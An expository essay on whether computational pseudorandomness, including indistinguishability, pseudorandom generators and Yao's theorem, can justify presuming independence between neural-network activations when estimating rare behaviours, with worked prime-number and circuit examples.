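# Can computational pseudorandomness justify assuming independence inside a neural network?

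## What it means to presume independence, and why it needs a justification

The presumption of independence is a rule for making estimates. If we know of no connection between two quantities, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages, and we correct the estimate if we later find a connection. Mathematicians use the rule to guess how prime numbers behave, and physicists use it for the molecules of a gas. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, want to use it to predict what neural networks will do.

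The rule often works, but it is much less clear why. One possible explanation comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Something can be completely determined and still look random to anyone with limited computing power. This explanation may not help with neural networks, because training adjusts the parts of a network to work together.

### Some vocabulary

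A random variable X is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number on a rolled die. Its expectation, written E[X], is its average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (3.5 for a die). Two random variables X and Y are independent if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities for the other, and in that case E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. The difference E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] is the covariance. It is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. An event can be treated as a random variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the expectation of that variable is the event's probability.

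A circuit is a fixed sequence of simple operations, or gates, that turns input bits or numbers into an output. Nothing inside it is random, but picking the inputs at random makes the value at every gate a random variable, and we can then ask how often the output is 1.

A neural network is a large circuit that works on numbers, with its units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Training makes many small changes to the weights to improve the network's outputs on examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so the activations are random only because the input varies, as with the values of the gates in a circuit.

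Presuming independence would save work. When a unit adds up 1,000 activations, the average of the total depends only on their 1,000 separate averages, but its variance also depends on the covariances of all 499,500 pairs. Presuming independence sets those covariances to zero.

### Primes that behave and primes that don't

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give a rule for estimating the probability that A and B both happen when we have an estimate for each but don't know how they are related: multiply the two estimates, and revise the result if we learn of a relation. They credit the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao, who described two versions in a 2012 blog post. Tao's "basic heuristic" is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. His "advanced heuristic" is for events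 with an obvious correlation and no other suspected ones. In that case, we condition on whatever causes the correlation, which means we consider each of its possible values separately and presume independence within each case.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13, are the standard example of presuming independence successfully. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N (ln is the natural logarithm). Nobody can compute the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, so we presume independence and multiply the two probabilities to get 1/(ln N)². This gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The estimate grows without limit as N increases, which supports the twin prime conjecture, the claim that there are infinitely many such pairs.

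The same argument applied to x and x + 1 again gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and so predicts infinitely many. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Presuming independence therefore gave probability 1 to a false conclusion. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probabilities from such arguments account for bad luck in how the numbers fall, but not for the possibility that somebody later notices a connection.

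Accounting for the connections between x and x + 2 improves the twin prime estimate too. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and other odd primes lowers that chance, and together the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The famous accuracy of the twin prime prediction comes from this corrected version. For primes up to 10¹⁵, a table in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* lists a true count of 1,177,209,242,304 pairs and a prediction of 1,177,208,491,860.6, an error of less than one part in a million. The uncorrected estimate, N/(ln N)², gives only about 0.84 trillion. Most of that gap comes from the missing correction, and the rest comes from treating primes as equally common all the way up to N.

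Much less has been proved. The best proven result in September 2026 was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, according to 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. In that interview, the statistician Weijie Su, who found the bound with the help of an OpenAI model, said the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved.

Some connections are harder to spot than evenness. Christiano and colleagues also try the rule on a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, with b no larger than a. For each a, the sum a³ + b³ lies between a³ and 2a³, a range of a³ numbers. Exactly a of those numbers have the form a³ + b³, and about 0.26a are perfect cubes. If the two properties are independent, about 0.26/a numbers should have both. Added up over all a, these expected counts grow without limit, though slowly, so the rule predicts infinitely many solutions, when in fact there are none.

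The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Experiment would hardly have revealed the mistake. A search up to a million finds no solutions where the rule predicts about three, and chance alone would produce that result about 5% of the time.

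### A circuit worked in full

A small circuit gives a version of the same problem that we can check by hand. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The circuit XOR(AND(a,b), AND(b,c)) takes three random bits a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the problem is to find how often it outputs 1.

Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. If the two gates were independent, exactly one of them would be 1 with probability (1/4)(3/4) + (3/4)(1/4) = 3/8. Here is what the circuit really does on its eight inputs:

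| a | b | c | AND(a,b) | AND(b,c) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 on two of the eight inputs, so the true probability is 1/4. The two AND gates, X and Y, both take b as an input, so both output 0 when b is 0. The output equals X + Y − 2XY, so the error comes entirely from E[XY], which is 1/8 rather than the 1/16 that independence would give.

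Tao's advanced heuristic corrects the estimate by treating the two values of b separately. When b is 0, the output is always 0. When b is 1, the two gates copy a and c, which are independent, so the output is 1 half the time. The average is 1/4. This is easy because only one bit is shared. Forty shared bits would require checking about a trillion cases, and in a typical network nearly every unit in a layer takes input from the same previous layer.

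Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, in which presuming independence at every gate produces 30/64 and the truth is 2/8. What they would like is a general procedure that starts from such guesses and corrects them as people point out connections. They call it a heuristic estimator: it takes a quantity and some arguments about that quantity and returns a revisable best guess. A program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it has a complete proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always returns a number. They want it to have six properties:

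- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero has a counterpart among the arguments that keeps the estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

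They knew of no estimator with all six, and their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. They don't require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, which would be too strict. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the starting guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1, but if B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1 and the guess has moved further from it.

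### Why anyone wants this for networks

We can estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. This works for common behaviour but fails for very rare behaviour, because an event with probability p shows up about once in 1/p runs.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example from AI safety. Suppose a second program flags a model's catastrophic outputs, and does so only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If we can tell from the model's structure that the three are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by counting flags would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

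Presuming independence can save an enormous number of runs, but it can also make the estimate wrong by an enormous factor. ARC's example stipulates that one has learned that the model's three conditions are independent. Suppose someone merely presumes this, and the conditions in fact always occur together. Then the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million runs would probably reveal the error, since about three of them would meet all the conditions at once. But if the joint rate were one in ten billion, still a hundred million times the estimate, three million runs would almost certainly include no such case. Those runs therefore cannot test the presumption in the range where it matters most, so it needs another justification.

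### Four possible justifications

The simplest defence of presuming independence appeals to ignorance. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a heuristic estimate as the expectation of someone who knows only certain facts. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. Someone who has computed none of them should guess 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true sum, 78. Presuming independence seems reasonable in the same way, because zero is the natural guess for a correlation when we have no reason to expect it to be positive or negative.

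Ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming independence, though. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Guessing 1/2 for each and multiplying gives 1/4 for AB. But AB is also either 0 or 1, so one could guess 1/2 for it directly. Doing the same for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) gives four guesses that add up to 2, although exactly one of the four products equals 1, so they must sum to 1. The 2022 paper uses this example to reject an estimator that always guesses the midpoint of the proven bounds. Another problem is that ignorance is a fact about the person making the estimate. Someone who sincerely overlooks the shared b in the circuit above will still estimate 3/8.

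The principle of maximum entropy is a more careful version of the same idea. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the principle is to adopt the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. If we know only the separate distributions of X and Y, that is the distribution in which they are independent. (The entropy of the pair is the sum of the two entropies minus their mutual information, which is zero for independent variables and positive otherwise.) If we also know how each relates to some third variable, the maximum-entropy distribution makes them independent conditional on that variable, which is Tao's advanced heuristic. This gives a unique answer and removes the trouble with the four products. But it is a rule for choosing a distribution, and the wiring of a circuit has already fixed the joint distribution of any two gates. Nothing in the principle implies that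 this real distribution is close to the most spread-out one.

A third defence is that the rule has a good track record. Schneider (2026) quotes Tao's remark that random models of the primes let number theorists confidently predict the answers to a large proportion of their open problems, with no clear way to prove them. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and it measures how often such arguments are available, not how often they are right. The rule also has known failures. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the best-known random model of the primes, in which each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x independently of the rest, gives wrong predictions for short intervals. Even a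 perfect record with primes would be weak evidence about networks, which, unlike primes, are shaped by training.

The remaining defence of presuming independence is that no observer with limited computing power could tell the difference. SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into strings of 256 bits, shows why one might believe this. If one treats the inputs to each of its operations as independent, every bit inside it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues use that to estimate a chance of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros. The same reasoning applies to any other output, so there should be roughly 37% of 256-bit strings that no 256-bit input produces. The output bits on a random 256-bit input are therefore not strictly independent coin flips. Yet no one knows a feasible way to tell them apart from coin flips, and an argument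 that shifted the estimated probability of an all-zero output by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be major news in cryptography.

Unlike ignorance, this is a claim about the variables themselves, and it is false for the two AND gates above. An observer here is an algorithm or circuit of limited size used to tell one distribution from another. A single extra AND gate can distinguish the real pair from an independent pair with the same averages, because it outputs 1 with probability 1/8 on the real pair and 1/16 on the independent one. The claim would be useful where it held. The later layers of a network are themselves a circuit of limited size, so if no such circuit could distinguish the real activations from independent numbers, replacing the activations with those numbers would barely change the network's average output.

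The fourth defence is at issue here. The designers of SHA-256 tried to remove every pattern that an outsider might exploit, whereas training keeps patterns that help later layers produce good outputs. Do a trained network's activations look independent to every observer of limited size, or does training create dependence that such an observer could find?

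## What it means to look random to an observer with limited computing power

Whether activations look independent depends on how we define "look", which complexity theorists do with a test. We draw a sample from one of two distributions and give it to an observer, which outputs 1 or 0. If the observer outputs 1 about equally often for samples from either distribution, it can't tell the two apart.

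### Distance and advantage

The statistical distance between two distributions measures how different they are to an observer with unlimited computing power. It is half the sum, over all possible values, of the absolute difference between each value's two probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) gives an equivalent form, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of values. A deterministic observer outputs 1 on some set of values, so its advantage, the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 on the two distributions, never exceeds the statistical distance.

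The pair AND(a,b) and AND(b,c) from the small circuit above makes a convenient example. We compare it with an independent pair that has the same averages:

| Values of the two gates | Probability, real pair | Probability, independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10/16 | 9/16 |
| 0, 1 | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| 1, 0 | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| 1, 1 | 2/16 | 1/16 |

The two probabilities in each row differ by 1/16, so the statistical distance is half of 4/16, or 1/8. The extra AND gate we used earlier as an observer has an advantage of only 1/16. A gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal has an advantage of 1/8, because it outputs 1 with probability 12/16 on the real pair and 10/16 on the independent one. No observer of any size can do better.

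With two bits, the best possible observer is a single gate. With long strings, it may be enormous, so it makes sense to ask what smaller observers can do. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) defines two distributions as ε-indistinguishable by size-S circuits if every circuit of size at most S has an advantage below ε. Because this definition uses specific values of S and ε, it can apply to an object of fixed size, such as a particular neural network.

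Most theorems use an asymptotic version instead. Each distribution becomes an infinite family, with one member for every length n. The observers are all algorithms, deterministic or randomized, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. Two families are computationally indistinguishable if every such observer has a negligible advantage, meaning that for every polynomial p the advantage eventually falls below 1/p(n) and stays there. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The definition uses this threshold because an event with negligible probability in one trial still has negligible probability of occurring at all in a polynomial number of trials. But the definition only constrains the advantage as n grows, so by itself it guarantees nothing at a particular length such as n = 200.

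### Why a single string can't look random

In this theory, looking random is a property of a process that produces strings, not of any individual string. Ten flips of a fair coin produce 0000000000 as often as 0110100010, on average once in 1,024 attempts, and neither string counts as more random than the other, even though the second looks it. A process that always outputs the same string is easy to tell from a random one, whichever string it outputs. For any fixed string of length n, we can build a circuit of roughly n gates that outputs 1 on that string and 0 on everything else. Its advantage at distinguishing the fixed process from a uniformly random one is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is nearly perfect.

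Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin called an individual string random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. Goldreich points out two drawbacks of this definition: no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, and by definition no short program can expand a short seed into a long random string. Shannon's information theory also rules out such expansion, because it treats only the uniform distribution, in which all strings are equally likely, as perfectly random. The computational definition is designed to allow it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly contrasts the cryptographic definition, which counts only tests that run in polynomial time, with Martin-Löf randomness, which requires a sequence to pass every computable test, however slow.

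### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that observers in some stated class can't distinguish from a random one. For example, a generator that turns a 100-bit seed into 200 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length. Suppose an observer outputs 1 exactly when its input is a string the generator can produce. It always outputs 1 on the generator's output, but it outputs 1 on a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The statistical distance between the generator's output and a random string is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an observer with unlimited computing power can distinguish them almost perfectly.

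The obvious way to build that observer is to run the generator on every seed and compare each output with the given string. At a trillion seeds per second, this would take about 40 billion years. Stopping early doesn't help much, because trying T distinct seeds gives an advantage of only about T/2¹⁰⁰, provided that few seeds share an output. The University of Ottawa notes describe the ideal generator as one for which no observer does substantially better than this brute-force search.

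Indistinguishability is demanding because it covers every test that a small circuit can carry out. No output bit can be noticeably biased, and no two output bits X and Y can be noticeably correlated, since a single AND gate would detect the correlation. If no observer has an advantage of ε or more, E[XY] lies within ε of 1/4, the value for independent fair bits. Multiplying the averages of X and Y therefore still approximates E[XY], even though every output bit is a fixed function of the same seed.

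The same reasoning applies to whole algorithms. Suppose a program uses random bits, and we replace them with a generator's output. If the program's behaviour changed noticeably, the program plus a check on its result would be an observer with a noticeable advantage. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that often makes random choices. If pseudorandom generators exist, quicksort must run nearly as fast on their output as on truly random bits.

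Most random number generators in everyday software don't meet this definition. Their designers check them against a list of statistical tests, and Goldreich warns that a generator that passes every test on the list may still fail another.

### Yao's theorem: unpredictable means indistinguishable

To show that a generator looks random to every efficient observer, it is enough to check observers that try to predict the next bit. A distribution on strings is next-bit unpredictable if no efficient predictor that reads the first few bits can guess the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a distribution is next-bit unpredictable exactly when efficient observers cannot distinguish it from uniform.

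One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a predictor, given the first i − 1 bits of the generator's output, guesses bit i correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. An observer can run this predictor on the first i − 1 bits of a string and output 1 if the guess matches bit i. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + δ on the generator's output and 1/2 on a random string, so its advantage is δ.

The other direction is more surprising, because an observer might pick up some diffuse pattern across the whole string that seems useless for predicting any particular bit. The proof uses a hybrid argument. It moves from a random string to the generator's output one bit at a time and finds a step at which the observer's behaviour changes. Let the output have m bits, g₁ to gₘ, and suppose some observer D outputs 1 on it with probability at least ε higher than on a random string. (If the probability is lower instead,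 swap D's answers.)

1. For each i from 0 to m, let the hybrid Hᵢ consist of the first i bits of the generator's output followed by m − i fresh coin flips. H₀ is then a completely random string, and Hₘ is the generator's output.
2. Let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. The total change, pₘ − p₀, is at least ε, and it is the sum of the m small changes p₁ − p₀, p₂ − p₁ and so on. At least one of these must be ε/m or more. Pick such a step and call it step i.
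3. Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ differ only in position i, which holds a coin flip in Hᵢ₋₁ and the true bit gᵢ in Hᵢ.
4. Now build a predictor for gᵢ. Take the bits g₁ to gᵢ₋₁, append a coin flip b as a trial value for gᵢ, fill the remaining positions with more coin flips and run D on the result. If D outputs 1, predict b. If D outputs 0, predict the opposite of b.
5. Half the time b equals gᵢ. D's input is then distributed as Hᵢ, and D outputs 1, which makes the prediction correct, with probability pᵢ. The other half of the time b is wrong. Let q be the probability that D outputs 1 in that case. The prediction is correct when D outputs 0, which has probability 1 − q. The predictor's overall success rate is therefore ½pᵢ + ½(1 − q).
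6. A coin flip in position i is right half the time and wrong half the time, so pᵢ₋₁ = ½(pᵢ + q), which gives q = 2pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ. Substituting, the success rate is ½ + pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, which is at least ½ + ε/m.

The predictor's coin flips are also unnecessary. Its success rate is an average over all their outcomes, so some fixed outcome does at least as well. Hardwiring that outcome makes the predictor a circuit barely larger than D.

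For example, consider a toy generator that takes a seed of two random bits, s and t, and outputs the three bits s, t and s XOR t. Let D output 1 if the number of 1s in the string is even. This is always true of the generator's output and true of a random string half the time, so D's advantage is 1/2. The hybrids H₀, H₁ and H₂ are all completely random, so p₀, p₁ and p₂ all equal 1/2, and the entire change comes at the last step. The recipe therefore gives a predictor for the third bit with success rate ½ + ½ = 1, which is possible because the third bit is always the XOR of the first two. Any two of the three bits are exactly independent, so checking only pairs would not reveal the dependence.

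### The price of many steps

The hybrid argument loses a factor of m, the number of output bits. An observer with advantage ε yields a predictor with an edge of only ε/m, so to rule out the observer we have to rule out much weaker predictors. Suppose a generator outputs 1,000 bits and no predictor of a given size is right more than 50.0001% of the time, an edge of one in a million. Then no observer of about that size has an advantage above 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. For a million output bits, the same assumption gives a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. To keep the advantage below one in a million for that output length, we would have to exclude predictors with an edge of one in a trillion. The loss matters less in cryptography because cryptographers typically assume edges like 2⁻⁸⁰, which still gives a bound of about 2⁻⁶⁰ for a million bits.

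The loss in the hybrid argument is sometimes real, not just an artefact of the proof. Goldreich applies the argument to observers that receive several independent samples from the same distribution, and the bound on their advantage also grows in proportion to the number of samples. Suppose X takes a particular value with probability one in a million, Y never takes it, and the two are otherwise alike. An observer's advantage in telling them apart is one in a million with a single draw and almost exactly one in a thousand with a thousand draws.

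Hybrid arguments also show that a generator that adds only one bit can be used to build one with a longer output. Each round expands a k-bit seed to k + 1 bits, outputs the last bit and uses the other k as the next seed, so d rounds produce d bits. If the one-bit generator's output is ε-indistinguishable from random, the d-bit output is dε-indistinguishable from random for somewhat smaller observers.

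### Random to whom?

Goldreich illustrates the theory with a coin toss. Alice flips a coin and Bob has to call it before it lands. If he calls before the flip, he wins half the time. If he calls while the coin is in the air, its motion has already determined the result, but he still wins half the time. Precise instruments don't help if he can't process their readings before the coin lands. But he may do much better with the same coin if the instruments feed a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion in time.

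The resources that matter most for a generator are the seed and time. In cryptography, the seed is secret, the generator has to be fast, and the observer is an attacker who may spend far more computing time than the generator does. The secrecy is essential, since anyone holding the seed can rerun the generator and compare. (Weights in a network are open to whoever is making the estimate, so it isn't obvious what would count as a secret seed there.)

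Derandomization removes coin flips from algorithms, and its requirements are looser than cryptography's. The observer is the algorithm whose coin flips we want to replace. It is not an adversary and its size is known, so the generator may take longer to run than the observer does. The seed doesn't need to be secret either, because we run the algorithm on the generator's output for every seed and count the answers. These looser requirements allow generators such as Nisan and Wigderson's, which can rest on different kinds of assumptions from those used in cryptography.

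### Functions and permutations that look random

Some uses need more pseudorandom bits than anyone could write down. For example, a truly random function from 128-bit strings to 128-bit strings would need a table with 2¹²⁸ entries. A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a short secret key. It is a family of functions, one for each key, and each is easy to compute with the key. An observer without the key can't tell a function with a random key from a truly random function, even if the observer can choose each input after seeing the outputs for earlier ones.

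*Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, opens with an early version of the idea from Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a Manchester computer that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict new ones. In 1984 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. The function applies the generator to the key, then keeps the left half of the output if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It repeats this step on the half it kept for each remaining input bit, and the last half kept is the function's value. A 128-bit input takes 128 runs of the generator, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible sequences of left and right choices.

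A pseudorandom permutation is like a pseudorandom function, except that each key gives a one-to-one rearrangement of all strings of a given length, and the observer has to tell it from a random rearrangement. Bogdanov and Rosen describe it as the model for block ciphers, such as the standard encryption method AES, which the recipient must be able to reverse. A random permutation differs from a random function only in never giving two inputs the same output. With 128-bit strings, an observer would need about 2⁶⁴ queries before it could expect to see a random function repeat an output.

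Pseudorandom functions also limit what efficient learners can learn. A number of examples proportional to the length of the key contains enough information, in principle, to predict the function well. But no efficient learner can do so, because an observer could use it to tell the function from a truly random one. The observer would train the learner on some of the function's values, test it on a new input, and answer "pseudorandom" if the prediction is right. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that if one-way functions (defined below) exist, small circuits can compute some functions that no polynomial-time learner can predict even slightly better than chance.

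### Transformers as observers

In recent experiments, the observers are neural networks trained to predict the output of weak generators. The simplest target is the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c and keeps the remainder after division by the modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2, even though the sequence looks jumbled. When m is a power of two and the sequence visits every number before repeating, the k-th lowest binary digit repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

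Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next number in such sequences. The models were trained on sequences using 1,024 values each of a and c and tested on sequences using other values, so they had to infer the rule from the numbers in each test sequence. Two-layer models, each trained for a single modulus, reached 100% test accuracy for moduli up to 2³². The number of earlier outputs a model needed grew only as about the fourth root of m, so going from 2¹⁶ to 2³² multiplied it by roughly 16.

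They also worked out much of the model's method. In a one-layer model with m = 2,048, accuracy jumped when the sequence reached lengths of 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each length, the model could look back that many places and copy one more low digit from the number there. It used weaker links at intermediate distances to predict the high digits. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest backward links, the model still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

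The permuted congruential generator is harder to predict. A version of it is the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library. It runs the same recurrence on a hidden number, then shifts, mixes, rotates and cuts down the digits before output. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models of up to about 50 million parameters on these generators and again tested them on unseen constants. For a modulus m between 2¹⁴ and 2²², a model needed about ½√m outputs to pass 90% accuracy, or 1,024 outputs when m = 2²². In a separate test on plain congruential sequences with m = 2¹⁶, the model received only the highest bit of each number and still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

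Large moduli were harder to learn. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch had reached only 4% accuracy by the end of its allotted training. Only models that had first learned smaller moduli, or saw some sequences from smaller moduli during training, made progress. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit hidden state, so if the ½√m rule continued to hold, a transformer would need about 2⁶³ (nine quintillion) outputs.

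NumPy's generator is not pseudorandom in the strict sense. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers its hidden state from just 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, given the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling method. Another common generator, the Mersenne Twister, has a state of 19,937 bits, but 624 outputs are enough to predict the rest. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) explains that this is because each new number depends on just three earlier ones, and reports that a neural network trained on the sequence picked out the same three. A sequence that one family of observers can't predict at one scale may be easy for an observer of another design to predict. Neither generator was meant for cryptography, and Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers could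 make progress in predicting one that was.

### What nobody has proved

No one has proved that cryptographic generators exist. Whether they do depends on whether one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input that produces f(x), except with negligible probability. The Ottawa notes give a very simple candidate, in which each output bit is the majority vote of five randomly chosen input bits.

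Cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function. If someone could invert it efficiently, they could test any string by looking for a seed that produces it. The search would often succeed on the generator's output and almost never on a random string, so it would distinguish the two.

Conversely, a pseudorandom generator is simple to build from a one-way function f if f rearranges the strings of each length. The seed is a random string x and a random set r of positions in x. The generator outputs f(x), then r, then the XOR of the bits of x at those positions. Everything before the final bit is exactly uniform. Those earlier bits determine the final bit, but a theorem that Goldreich presents shows that no efficient algorithm can use them to predict it noticeably better than chance. Since any efficient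 algorithm that distinguished the output from uniform could be turned into such a predictor, the whole output is pseudorandom, and it is one bit longer than the seed. The construction for one-way functions in general is much more complicated.

The existence of one-way functions would in turn imply that P differs from NP, which no one has proved. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Checking that a function maps x to a given output is easy if the function is easy to compute, as a one-way function must be. If P equalled NP, finding such an x would be easy too, so no one-way function could exist. A proof that cryptographic generators exist would therefore prove that P differs from NP. The reverse isn't known to hold, because P and NP could differ due to problems that are hard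 only on a few rare inputs, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on almost all inputs.

AI systems have recently proved several major results close to this question, but have not settled it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, one of the results Aaronson (2026) singles out in *The Mathocalypse*. It means that algorithms with very little memory, roughly enough to keep track of a few positions in the input, can decide nothing more with coin flips than without them. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of the results released that day brought P versus NP any closer. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result doesn't carry over to P versus NP because circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates may be much more powerful than circuits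 that only do algebra. It says P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

Distributions that fool every small observer certainly exist. If we pick 2³² strings of 200 bits at random and use a 32-bit seed to select one from the list, then for any one circuit, the chance that its rate of outputting 1 on the list differs from its rate on all 200-bit strings by more than 0.01 is below 2⁻¹²³⁹⁰⁰⁰. Only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits can be described in a million bits, so the list almost certainly fools all of them. But the list takes up 107 gigabytes, and nobody has proved that any short, fast procedure would do as well against observers that may run longer than it does.

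## Independence relative to an observer

If two strings together look random to an observer, the error from presuming them independent has a simple bound. Suppose no observer in some class has an advantage above e at telling the pair (X, Y) from a pair (U, V) of independent, uniformly random strings. Let f and g be functions with values between 0 and 1, simple enough for an observer in the class to compute both and multiply the results. Then E[f(X)g(Y)] differs from E[f(X)]E[g(Y)] by at most 3e. The proof goes from one to the other in four steps:

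1. An observer can compute f on the first string and g on the second, and output 1 with probability equal to their product. It outputs 1 with probability E[f(X)g(Y)] on the real pair and E[f(U)g(V)] on the random pair, so these two numbers differ by at most e.
2. U and V are independent, so E[f(U)g(V)] equals E[f(U)]E[g(V)] exactly.
3. Another observer can ignore the second string and output 1 with probability f. So E[f(U)] and E[f(X)] also differ by at most e. Since g never exceeds 1, replacing E[f(U)] with E[f(X)] changes the product by at most e.
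4. Replacing E[g(V)] with E[g(Y)] costs at most another e, for the same reason.

The same bound holds for every such f and g. For example, f might check whether X has more 1s than 0s, while g checks whether Y starts with ten 0s.

The error is an absolute amount, which matters for rare events. Suppose f and g each detect something that happens once in a million runs, so the estimate, which is the product of their averages, is 10⁻¹². If e is 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.003, three billion times the estimate. If e is 2⁻⁸⁰, as cryptographers often assume, the estimate is correct to within a few parts in a trillion.

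### Computational independence

To justify multiplying the averages of two activations, it is better to compare the pair with the product of its marginals (the distribution of each variable on its own) than with random strings. Two independent gates that each output 1 a quarter of the time are easy to tell from fair coins, but we can still multiply their averages. X and Y are computationally independent if no observer in the class has more than a tiny advantage δ at telling the real pair from a pair drawn independently with the same marginals. Only the first of the four steps is then necessary, and the error from multiplying the averages is at most δ.

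The two AND gates that share the input b fail this test, because a single extra gate can distinguish their outputs, with an advantage of 1/8, from two independent bits with the same individual probabilities.

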